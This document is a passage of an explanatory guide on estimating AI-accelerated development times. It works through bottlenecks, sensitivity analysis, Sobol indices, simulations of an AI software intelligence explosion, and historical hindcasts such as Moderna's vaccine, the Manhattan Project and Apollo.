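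Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised equipment can take over a year. A personal blog post, *Thoughts on AI Buildout 1*, gives 4 to 7 years for a new American substation or transmission line and 3 to 5 years for a gas power plant. An estimator should check such figures with a power company, but they show why the estimate for a project that needs its own electricity supply has to include the time to build it. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* puts the backlog of American construction projects at close to a decade of work for the present workforce. PwC sells advice on such problems, so it has some interest in making them look serious.

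Physical limits explain only part of these times. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more, although concrete hardens just as fast there. *Construction*, a chapter of an online book, reports that an American house takes longer to build today than in 1970. It attributes this to regulation, the industry's division into many small firms, and the differences between projects. Robots could work on a building site overnight, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for a permit.

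| Task | What physics or biology fixes | What people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Grow cells for a test | How fast the cells divide | Whether anyone is there to start the next batch at night |
| Build a factory | Hardening concrete, heating and cooling of equipment | Permits, working hours, how much work goes on at once |
| Deliver an instrument | Shipping, slow steps in making its parts | The supplier's queue and stock |
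| Connect to the power grid | Time to build the line | Land rights, safety studies, the queue of other applicants |
| Run a clinical trial | How long the effect takes to appear | Recruitment, paperwork, the regulator's review |

A clinical trial contains both kinds of delay. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections to show whether the vaccine works, and one participant in 200 catches the disease each month. With 10,000 participants, the infections take three months to accumulate. With 30,000, they take one month, which is partly why the COVID-19 vaccine trials were so large. But if the regulator wants to know whether protection lasts for two years, the trial must run for two years however many participants it has. AI could write the application and analyse the results in a day, but it could shorten the two years only by finding an earlier sign, such as a level of antibodies, that reliably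 predicted lasting protection. Researchers would need evidence from people to show that the sign was reliable.

The estimator can calculate the project's time once under today's rules and once with only the physically unavoidable delays. The real time will probably lie between the two. The second estimate shouldn't be the default, because some approvals exist to catch dangerous mistakes, and a government might add rules if AI made research much faster.

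Removing one delay often exposes another. Suppose a team wants to build an automated laboratory. The permit takes 12 months, construction then takes nine months, and installing the instruments takes three more. The team orders the instruments on the first day and they arrive after 14 months, before the building is ready, so the laboratory opens after 24 months. If the government issued the permit in one month, the building would be ready after ten months, but the team would then wait four months for the instruments. The laboratory would open after 17 months, so cutting 11 months from the permit would save only seven months overall.

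### When to build the tools first

A team has to decide whether a better tool would repay the time needed to make it. If it stops other work while it builds the tool, the tool is worth having only when:

time to build the tool < rounds remaining × time saved per round

Suppose the molecular-tool project has 20 rounds left, and each takes only five weeks because AI does the design instantly. The remaining work would take 100 weeks in the present laboratory. An automated laboratory would cut each round to two weeks, mostly by making and measuring tools faster. This would save 60 weeks, so pausing the project to build the automated laboratory would be worthwhile if construction took less than 60 weeks.

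With a large AI workforce, the team could keep working in the old laboratory until the new one opened, then move.

| Time to build the new laboratory | Rounds finished by then | Total if work continues meanwhile | Total if the team stops to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.4 | 71 weeks | 92 weeks |
| 17 months | 14.8 | 84 weeks | 114 weeks |
| 2 years | All 20 | 100 weeks | 144 weeks |

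The laboratory would save 16 weeks with the one-month permit, but with the 12-month permit it would open after the project had finished. Whether an automated laboratory would help this project therefore depends on how long it would take to build, which Kokotajlo and titotal disagree about.

The answer also depends on how good the AI is at design. If better simulation reduced the project to five rounds, the old laboratory would complete them in 25 weeks, well before a new one could be built, even if construction took only a year. A project with 200 rounds left would gain from the new laboratory in every row of the table.

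The same choice arises when a project needs many machines. Binder relies on the turnpike theorem, according to which a planner with enough time should first expand the industries that grow fastest and switch to the final product only near the end. Suppose a project needs 100,000 machines, and a factory can either make 1,000 a year or use its output to double its own capacity every year. Making the machines directly would take 100 years. Expanding for three years first would raise capacity to 8,000 a year and cut the total time to 15.5 years. Expanding for six years would raise capacity to 64,000 a year and cut the total to 7.6 years, but expanding for eight years would bring the total back up to 8.4 years. If the project needed only 1,000 machines, the factory should start making them immediately and finish in one year, because expanding for a year first would raise the total to 18 months.

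## A worked estimate and a test of its assumptions

Developing a new battery takes theory, laboratory work and construction, so it is a convenient example for a complete estimate. All the numbers below are invented. The project starts with an idea for a new chemistry and ends when a pilot factory (a small plant for testing a manufacturing process) makes its first working batteries.

People without AI would first spend three years on theory to find promising materials. They would then do 40 rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the last. Each round would take nine weeks: three to think about what to try, two to build test cells and four to test them. Finally, they would need 0.3 years to design the pilot factory and 1.7 years for the machines to arrive and start working properly. The human-only time is three years plus 360 weeks plus two years, or 11.9 years.

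In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more. All times are in years.

| Change | Theory | Rounds | Factory | Total | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 3.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 1 |
| AI workers think 50 times faster | 0.06 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Parallel tests cut 40 rounds to 15 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Building takes half a week and testing two weeks | 0.06 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
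| Delivery and commissioning take 0.8 years | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

In the first step, AI workers do all the thinking with a speed factor of 50. Three years of theory become about three weeks, and the three weeks of thinking in each round become ten hours. But the whole project goes only 1.9 times as fast, because building, testing and delivery take as long as before. They now account for 98% of the total time.

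The team then runs several tests at once, so it needs fewer rounds. In the idealised search described earlier, where each test shows which side of it the answer lies on, running six tests at once would cut 40 rounds to 15. Battery experiments are rarely that tidy, so the team would probably need equipment for more than six tests at once to get the same reduction.

Rounds are shorter because robots assemble the test cells and equipment runs all night. Testing still takes two weeks because the cells need that long to charge and discharge enough times.

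The last step, faster delivery, has little to do with how capable the AI is. The team might pay its suppliers to move it up the queue. People working without AI could do the same, but it would cut their project only from 11.9 years to 11.0. The same 0.9 years is more than a third of the 2.5 years the project takes with AI.

### Testing one assumption at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to change one assumption, keep the others fixed and recalculate the total. Doing this from the 2.5-year case shows which further improvements would save the most time. The table compares the results with those for the same battery project without AI and for a mostly theoretical technology.

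| Change | Battery with AI (2.5 years) | Battery with people only (11.9 years) | Theoretical technology with AI (2.4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think twice as fast | Saves 2% | Saves 24% | Saves 41% |
| Halve building and testing time | Saves 14% | Saves 19% | Saves 5% |
| Halve delivery and commissioning time | Saves 34% | Saves 7% | Saves 4% |

The theoretical technology requires theoretical work that would take people 100 years and AI workers two. It then needs five rounds of experiments, each as long as a round in the 2.5-year battery case, and 0.2 years for delivery. Thinking still takes most of the time even at 50 times human speed, so speeding it up further would save a lot of time.

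For the battery, ranking the three changes by time saved gives the opposite order once AI does the thinking. Faster thinking saves the most time when people do the work, but the least when AI workers already think 50 times faster. An estimator who had tested the assumptions on the human-only project would therefore have studied thinking speed, even though changing it saves the least time in the AI project.

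Testing only one change to an input can also hide how that input affects the estimate over the rest of its range. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a fuller version of the method, in which the analyst moves each input across its whole range and plots the result. With 15 short rounds and 1.7 years for delivery, the battery would take 6.6 years if the AI workers thought at human speed, 2.8 years at ten times human speed, 2.5 years at 50 times and 2.4 years if their thinking were instant. It therefore hardly matters for this project whether AI thinks 50 or 5,000 times faster than people.

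### What these tests miss

Most published sensitivity analyses still tested one assumption at a time, according to *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017). The main fault of this method is that it can't detect interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The time for experiments is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round, so the savings from reducing each one overlap. Starting from the 6.4-year case, cutting the rounds to 15 saves 2.9 years, and shortening each round saves 2.7 years. Doing both saves 3.9 years rather than 5.6, because shortening a round saves nothing if the team no longer does that round. The first table therefore understates the value of shorter rounds. They save only one year there because they come after the cut in the number of rounds.

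Parallel tasks cause a worse error. Suppose the factory's 1.7 years cover two jobs done at the same time, constructing the building and making the machines, and each takes the full 1.7 years. Halving either one saves nothing because the team still waits for the other, so someone testing them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Halving both saves 0.85 years, a third of the whole project.

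### Changing all the assumptions at once

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by varying all the uncertain inputs together. The estimator gives each input a range and specifies how likely each part of that range is. A computer picks a random value for every input, calculates the project time, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the project finishes within a given time, such as two or three years.

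For the battery, suppose the number of rounds ranges from 5 to 25, the length of a round from one to four weeks, and delivery from 0.8 to 2.6 years. Every value within each range is equally likely, and thinking speed stays at 50. Fractions of a round are allowed to keep the arithmetic simple. The median project time is then about 2.5 years, with an 80% interval from 1.6 to 3.3 years. The project finishes within two years in about 25% of draws and takes more than three in 22%.

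The estimator can then work out how much each input contributes to this spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X, for a result Y, is:

first-order index = variance of (average Y for each value of X) ÷ variance of Y

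Equivalently, the first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the exact value of X (*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, 2022). The total index also includes every interaction that involves X, so a total index well above the first-order index means that X interacts strongly with at least one other input.

The variance in the battery example can be calculated by hand. When every value in a range is equally likely, the variance is the width of the range squared, divided by 12. Delivery has a range of 1.8 years, so its variance is 0.27. A similar calculation gives 0.149 for the rounds as a whole. The total variance is 0.419, and delivery accounts for 64% of it.

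| Input | Range | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and commissioning | 0.8 to 2.6 years | 64% | 64% |
| Number of rounds | 5 to 25 | 18% | 21% |
| Length of a round | 1 to 4 weeks | 15% | 17% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because they include the interaction between the number and length of rounds twice, once for each input. This interaction accounts for only about 2% of the variance, so testing the inputs separately would not have been very misleading here, but the estimator couldn't have been sure of that without checking.

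An estimator can safely fix the value of an input whose total index is close to zero. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, because the input might matter a great deal in combination with others. In the earlier example, an estimator who looked only at separate effects might have stopped studying both the building and the machines.

Calculating the indices for a large model can take a lot of computing power because each index requires many runs. Analysts often reduce the computation by running the tests on a simpler model that approximates the original. This is rarely necessary for a task graph with a few dozen tasks, because it is quick to calculate.

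### When one input dwarfs the others

When an estimate divides a human-only time by a progress multiplier, the same method shows which of the two deserves more study. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the human-only time of one step in their takeoff forecast. This example assumes that the time and the multiplier are independent and that both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. It also assumes that the upper end of the multiplier's 80% interval is ten times the lower end, such as 8 to 80.

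Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(calendar time) = log(human-only time) − log(multiplier)

The variances of the two logarithms then add. Each variance is proportional to the squared width of its interval on a logarithmic scale. The human-only interval spans a factor of 165, which has a base-ten logarithm of 2.22. The multiplier's interval spans a factor of ten, which has a logarithm of 1. The human-only time therefore accounts for 2.22² ÷ (2.22² + 1²), or 83%, of the total variance.

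In this example, the 80% interval for the calendar time spans a factor of about 270. Knowing the exact multiplier would reduce that factor only to 165, while knowing the exact human-only time would reduce it to 10. So better surveys of how much AI speeds up research would hardly narrow the forecast for this step.

The lognormal shape is a simplification. A lognormal distribution with an interval from 2.3 to 380 years would have a median of about 30 years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is 19, so the 83% doesn't describe their simulation.

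The inputs do not interact here because the calculation uses logarithms. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states the general rule that an input's first-order and total indices are equal only if its effect is added to everything else. When the same example is measured in ordinary years, however, the human-only time alone accounts for 44% of the variance, the multiplier alone for 1%, and their interaction for the remaining 55%.

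The interaction is so large because a few draws combine a very long human-only time with a low multiplier, and the resulting times dominate the variance. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for calculating these indices, lists this as a known weakness, since variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are very skewed. For development times that could range from months to centuries, it is usually better to calculate the indices on the logarithm of time. Estimators should state which scale their indices refer to.

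### A simulation of the software intelligence explosion

Forethought used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how far AI could improve itself through better software alone, on a fixed supply of chips. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that software had been doubling every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. The new AI researchers immediately make software progress several times faster. After that, each doubling changes how long the next one takes:

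next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. With the median values of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. As software approaches its physical limits, r falls towards zero, so the acceleration eventually ends.

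| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of more researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits is equally likely to take any value in its range. The other three inputs follow a log-uniform distribution, in which a value is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8.

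In 57% of draws, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year or less, and in 18% at least ten years do. The same amounts of progress fit into four months or less in 41% and 12% of draws, respectively. As before, three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress.

The ranges determine some of these results almost directly. In the simulation, progress accelerates at the start whenever r is above 1, and 58% of values in a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 are above 1. Forethought's statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate therefore follows from the choice of that range.

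The range comes from evidence and a good deal of judgement. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it because better training also makes AI more capable. It then raised the estimate to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training, lowered it to 1.7 because the supply of chips is fixed, and lowered it again to 1.2 because research gets harder over time. Without that last adjustment, a range of the same relative width would have given a 74% chance of acceleration.

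Forethought also concludes that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major change in how AI works. This follows from the inputs too, because they place the limits of software at most 16 years' worth of progress away. The conclusion may well be right, but the simulation isn't evidence for it. Forethought estimated the distance to the limits partly by guesswork and calls it a "massive remaining uncertainty".

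Two variants test the model's structure as well as its inputs. Allowing for the time needed to train new AI systems hardly changes the results. Starting earlier, with AI that gradually speeds up research, raises the share of draws with ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. But Forethought also raised r and the distance to the limits in this variant, and suggests that those changes explain the increase. Checking this would require changing the structure and the inputs separately.

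### Which uncertainty matters most for AI research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli went further and calculated Sobol indices. He asked whether AI research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, it does so only if research per chip (efficiency) rises fast enough and the number of tasks that only people can do falls fast enough.

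He drew values for six inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws and the condition on human tasks held in 85%. Both held in 49% of draws, and those were the draws that produced an explosion.

| What someone learns exactly | Share of the uncertainty it removes |
|---|---|
| How fast AI becomes more efficient | 45% |
| How fast research staff has grown | 11% |
| How work is spread between short and long tasks | 2% |
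| How easily one research task can replace another | 2% |
| How much of the growth in time horizons is due to software | 1% |
| How fast time horizons grow | 0% |
| All of these except efficiency | 24% |

Efficiency alone removes 45%, and the other five inputs together remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, so removing it would require studying both. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

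The growth rate of METR's time horizons has a low index, despite the attention the time horizons receive. Knowing it exactly would settle almost nothing about this question, because the condition it affects holds in most draws anyway. The ease of replacing one research task with another also has a low index, although it makes an enormous difference in Jones's model of research. This is because Jones calculates how much faster research would go, whereas Tadepalli calculates only whether it would keep accelerating. An index applies to one model and one question, so an estimator can't reuse it for another.

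Even the main result depends on how Tadepalli combined his sources. The efficiency condition requires AI's efficiency to grow faster than the research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Four sources give efficiency growth of 3.2-, 2.7-, 2.5- and 1.1-fold a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the first, because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it, and a sixth to each of the others. That gives 2.5-fold, just above the threshold. Equal weights would give 2.2-fold, and the condition would fail in more than half the draws.

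With 200,000 draws, the random error in the 49% is only about a tenth of a percentage point. More draws would reduce that error but would not resolve the disagreement among the sources. Tadepalli writes that the 49% is only the share of draws that produce an explosion, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and not the probability of an explosion.

### How sensitive other forecasting models are

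*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods of forecasting when AI will match human abilities. It was written at RAND, a policy research organisation, where language models did most of the drafting and people checked the facts. One group of models, called biological anchors, compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of the brain's computing power. The review calls the parameter sensitivity of these models "extreme", because modest changes to the biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades.

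The review also covers an earlier model by Tom Davidson of how AI speeds up its own development. That model's results depend most on how quickly AI takes over research tasks and how many it can eventually do, both of which are very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model independently. They recommend that outsiders challenge the main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with what happens.

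These models forecast when AI will arrive, whereas a bottom-up estimate assumes that AI already exists, so its sensitivity isn't necessarily "extreme". Halving any one of the times in the battery estimate changes the result by at most a third. But an estimate for a nanofactory could easily be as sensitive as the biological anchors, because it depends on discoveries that might take months or decades.

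A Monte Carlo simulation that varies only the durations won't show how much the estimate depends on the definition of the endpoint, so the estimator has to repeat the whole estimate for each definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Inputs that move together

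The simulations above mostly draw each input independently, but in a real project inputs often share a cause. A generous budget would pay for faster delivery of the factory machines and for more test equipment, so short delivery times would tend to go with few rounds. If the estimator draws them independently, slow and fast steps cancel out too often and the range of results is too narrow.

The error can be large. In the earlier example, the 80% interval for calendar time spanned a factor of 270. If AI gives the smallest speedup on the problems that take people longest, with a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms, the interval spans a factor of about 710. If AI gives the largest speedup on those problems, with a correlation of +0.5, the interval spans a factor of only 84. The median is the same in all three cases.

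Dividing the variance among correlated inputs is also harder. *The Uranie platform* (2018) introduces the usual indices for independent inputs. When two inputs tend to rise together, learning one gives information about the other, so there is no unique way to divide the variance between them.

A practical solution is to draw a value for the common cause first. For the battery, the computer could pick a large or small budget, then pick the delivery time and the number of rounds from ranges that fit that budget. Tadepalli did something similar with the growth of research staff, which appears in both of his conditions. He used the same value for both within each draw.

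It is sometimes better to draw a combined quantity than its parts. Forethought's simulation draws r and p separately, even though r depends on p and on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought defends this by saying that the best evidence, which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results, is about r itself. For a given r, a high p implies that research is also getting harder quickly. This seems a sensible reason to draw r directly, and Forethought adds that its uncertainty about the values themselves matters far more than this choice.

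### Ranges and missing tasks

The width of a range can change which input appears most important. In the battery simulation, delivery ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 years and accounted for 64% of the variance. If a supplier guaranteed delivery and commissioning in 1.5 to 1.9 years, the average would stay at 1.7 years, but delivery would account for only 8% of the variance and the number of rounds would become the largest source, at 48%. Halving the delivery time would still shorten the project by about a third. Changing one assumption is therefore useful for finding what would save time, while the indices identify the input that the estimator most needs to learn more about.

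An estimator who picks the same relative range for every input, such as half to double, is ranking the inputs partly by habit. It is better to base each range on evidence about that input, such as suppliers' records for deliveries and the team's own history for the length of rounds. When the evidence doesn't settle a range, the estimator can run the simulation with a narrow one and a wide one, and report whether the conclusion changes.

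No choice of ranges accounts for a task that isn't in the model. AI Futures (2025) cautions that nobody should completely trust its model of AI progress, or any other, because it includes only the factors its authors consider most important. In the battery example, the model might omit a test that buyers will want, to prove that the batteries still work after a year of use. If the team can't shorten this test or start it before the pilot factory produces batteries, the project takes 3.5 years instead of 2.5, which is outside the 80% interval from 1.6 to 3.3 years.

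If people had done the project without AI, the same test would have added only 8% to its length. A task list that seems nearly complete for a human project can therefore omit a large part of an AI project, because AI shortens the listed tasks but not the missing one. Estimators looking for missing tasks should concentrate on those that involve waiting.

The order of the tasks is also an assumption. If the team could order the factory machines before it had finished the chemistry, delivery would overlap with the experiments and the 2.5-year project would take about 1.8 years. Shorter rounds of experiments would then save no time, since the experiments would already end before the machines arrived.

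### How to report the result

An estimate should be only as precise as its inputs justify. Forethought lists 57% and 18% in its table but rounds them to about 60% and 20% in its summary, where it advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. For the battery, "between one and a half and three and a half years" is better than "1.6 to 3.3 years".

The estimator should also state which runs the result leaves out. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an account of Davidson's earlier model, gives a median of 3.6 years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, counting only the runs that reach the second point before 2100. Leaving out the slowest runs probably makes the typical result look faster, but is reasonable if the reader knows about it.

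If there is a 30% chance that the battery chemistry never works, the median of 2.5 years describes only the successful projects. Including the failures raises the median to about 2.9 years. A short table of dates is clearer than either median.

| Time since the AI became available | Chance that the pilot factory works |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 70% |

These probabilities still assume that AI workers think 50 times as fast as people, that robots build the test cells and that the task list is complete. Anyone reporting an estimate should list such assumptions next to the result, along with the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty. They should also share the model, as Forethought does with a website where readers can enter their own values. Someone who buys factory equipment could then enter a better range for delivery time and see how much the estimate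 changes.

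## Checking the method against past development times

Nobody has yet used a large AI workforce to develop a technology from start to finish, so there is no real result to compare with a complete bottom-up estimate. Researchers can still test parts of the method on past projects by checking how well an estimator predicts the time people need, how much faster a project goes when one task becomes almost instant, and how much time extra money and staff save. They can also check forecasts of AI progress whose target dates have passed.

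### Designing a fair hindcast

The first decision in a hindcast is which projects to include. An estimator who picks famous inventions will get almost only successes. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, there is still no vaccine that works. To include failures like this, the estimator could choose every project that one funding agency started in a particular year, before checking how any of them ended.

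The estimator then reads only what people had written by the start date and predicts how long each project would take with its planned staff and budget. The estimator can't use the final budget, because projects often get more money after they fall behind.

A good way to score a prediction is to divide the actual development time by the predicted time. A two-year error is serious for a two-year project but trivial for a 40-year one, and the ratio accounts for this. The projects in the next table are invented.

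| Project | Predicted years | Actual years | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |

The right average for ratios is the geometric mean. The four ratios multiply to 3.6, and the fourth root of 3.6 is 1.4, so the projects typically took 1.4 times as long as the estimator expected. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this average. If errors are counted regardless of direction, project C is wrong by a factor of 2, and the typical error is a factor of 1.9. Unfinished projects can still be scored. For example, someone who predicted in 1984 that an AIDS vaccine would take ten years was too optimistic by a factor of at least four.

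These errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest is to predict that every project will take as long as the median past project in its field. If that prediction is as accurate as the task graph's, the graph has not improved the estimates.

Even a very good method would make sizeable errors. According to the National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992), careful studies of photocopiers, computer workstations and cars found that one company could take twice as long as another to complete a similar project. If one company needs two years and another needs four, the best single prediction for both is 2.8 years, which is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in each case.

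The estimator should also check the ranges. If someone gives 80% intervals for 20 projects, about 16 of the actual times should fall inside them. A single prediction is hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with a verdict on each, marks as false a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025, but 60% forecasts should be wrong about four times in ten.

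### How hindsight gets into the task graph

Someone who knows how a project ended will find it hard to draw the graph that people would have drawn at the start. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed a way to separate the rare, easily split form of uranium from the common one. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that gaseous diffusion and centrifuges seemed the best methods in December 1941. Centrifuges proved too difficult, and the project cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation.

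An estimator today might judge the centrifuge by what happened after 1941 instead of by what was known then. They might leave it out or give it a low chance because it failed, or give it too high a chance because it later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

Hindsight can also add tasks to an estimate that nobody foresaw at the time. The Manhattan Project first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its physicists realised that plutonium made in reactors would start its chain reaction too early for this to work, so they had to squeeze it with explosives instead. A hindcast from 1942 should not set aside a year for this second design, because nobody knew then that it would be needed. It could fairly include a general allowance for unforeseen tasks, if the estimator based its size on other projects.

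One precaution is to have the graph drawn by someone who doesn't know the history, and to require a document from before the start date for every task. A language model trained only on text from before that date could also draw it. An ordinary model's training data includes the result, and instructing the model to ignore it would probably not be enough.

### Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, about as fast as anyone could expect of an AI. This makes the vaccine's development a natural test of what happens to a project when design takes almost no time.

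Gigafact gives the dates up to the first injection. Phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine works, began on 27 July 2020, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2*. Health Desk's *What do we know about the Moderna vaccine so far* dates the first result to 16 November. Moderna dates its presentation to the American regulator to 17 December, and the regulator authorised emergency use the next day.

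| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine from the published genetic sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Make the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Check and ship the batch | 7 to 24 February | 17 |
| Prepare for the first injection | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Run early trials and prepare phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Run phase 3 until the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
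| Apply for authorisation and receive it | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |
| Total | | 342 |

Instant design would have saved two of the 342 days, or 0.6%. If AI and robots had also made the batch instantly and the first injection had taken place on 11 January, the project would have taken 277 days, making it only 1.23 times as fast.

The trials up to the first result took 245 days, and some of that time was unavoidable. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* describes the plan for phase 3, in which 30,000 adults at 89 sites would each get two injections of either vaccine or placebo, 28 days apart. The regulator also wanted at least half of the participants to have been observed for two months after their second injection. Even with instant recruitment, about three months had to pass between the start of phase 3 and the application.

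Moderna saved time by overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another. A timeline from Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm behind Moderna, shows that the American government awarded Moderna up to $483 million on 16 April. Moderna announced a deal with the manufacturer Lonza on 1 May to make up to a billion doses a year, and got permission to start phase 2 on 12 May. It didn't announce the first results from phase 1 until 18 May. If those results had been bad, much of the money would have been wasted.

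The manufacturing deal didn't speed up authorisation, but it meant that doses had already been made when authorisation came. AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID19 Developments in 2020* records that the United States still missed its goal of giving 20 million people a first dose by the end of the year. A hindcast that ends with authorisation would therefore give a different answer from one that ends with mass vaccination.

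The 342 days also leave out the research that made a two-day design possible. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, here one from the surface of the virus. MDWiki's *Moderna COVID-19 vaccine* notes that the mRNA has modified building blocks. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 that such modifications reduce the body's immune reaction to mRNA. Other researchers, studying the related virus MERS, had learned to hold the surface protein in a useful shape. Just before the pandemic, Moderna hoped to sell its first mRNA vaccine "in the next few years", according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*.

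Development took about 15 years, rather than 11 months, if we count from 2005. Faster thinking would have saved almost nothing after January 2020, but it might have saved years before then, when researchers didn't yet know how to make such a vaccine. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show that AI could barely speed up vaccines.

The Covid-19 vaccine also allows a comparison between estimating from past development times and estimating from the steps required. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years, so a prediction based on that record would have been about four times too long. Anthony Fauci, who led the American government's infectious disease institute and knew which steps the new vaccine needed, said early in 2020 that it would take a year to 18 months. This favours working through the steps, although one well-remembered success is weak evidence.

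### What money and staff bought in crash programmes

Crash programmes are the closest historical parallel to suddenly giving a project an enormous workforce. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people and took just under three years, from the army setting up its organisation for the bomb in August 1942 to the first test in July 1945.

Much of the money went on trying several methods at once. Scherer reports that the American authorities initially backed five ways of making bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the top-ranked one would have been risky.

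The supply of enriched uranium set the date of the Hiroshima bomb. The rest of the weapon was ready in early May 1945, but the project didn't finish the last uranium part until 24 July. More separation plants, or scientists who found a faster way to separate uranium, might have brought the date forward, but more weapon designers would have made no difference.

The slowest step in developing the plutonium bomb was working out the implosion design that replaced the gun. This took about a year, much of it spent on calculations and experiments with explosives. AI workers could have done the calculations quickly, so they might have sped up the plutonium bomb more easily than the uranium one. Applying a single multiplier to the whole Manhattan Project would miss this difference.

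The American Apollo programme took a little over eight years to land people on the moon, from President Kennedy's speech in May 1961 to the landing in July 1969. At its peak, about 400,000 people worked on it. The landing date depended largely on the lunar module, the craft that carried two astronauts down to the surface. NASA didn't choose a company to build the module until November 1962, because it first had to decide how to get to the moon. Astronauts first flew the module in March 1969, four months before the landing.

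A fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967 and stopped crewed flights for about 21 months. The pause probably delayed the moon landing by much less, because the lunar module wasn't ready anyway, and NASA sent Apollo 8 around the moon without one in December 1968. A hindcast that added 21 months for the fire would wrongly put the whole pause on the critical path.

We can't tell from either programme how much time the money saved, because nobody ran a cheaper version alongside it. For the bomb, the closest thing to a cheaper version is the British programme. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, so a far smaller programme took about twice as long as the American one. But the British already knew that a bomb would work, and some of their scientists had helped to build the first. They would have taken longer without these advantages, so the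 comparison understates how much time the Americans saved by running a larger programme. The comparison is also too rough to determine the exponent for adding researchers.

The famous programmes are also the ones that succeeded. President Nixon signed a law in 1971 that began the "war on cancer", and decades of well-funded research have improved treatment but not produced a general cure. More money can pay for more attempts, but this is of limited use when nobody knows which approaches to try.

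### Studies of the trade-off between time and cost

Economists have tried to estimate how much more a faster project costs. This is hard to measure because people can rarely repeat the same project under controlled conditions, as Scherer (1966) observed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. He therefore calculated the trade-off between time and cost from simple assumptions.

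Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are ten independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, and that each takes one period to try. Trying all ten at once takes one period and means paying for all ten. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes about 4.5 periods on average and means paying for about 4.5 approaches. The overall chance of success is the same either way, so trying all ten at once costs a little over twice as much and is about 4.5 times as fast.

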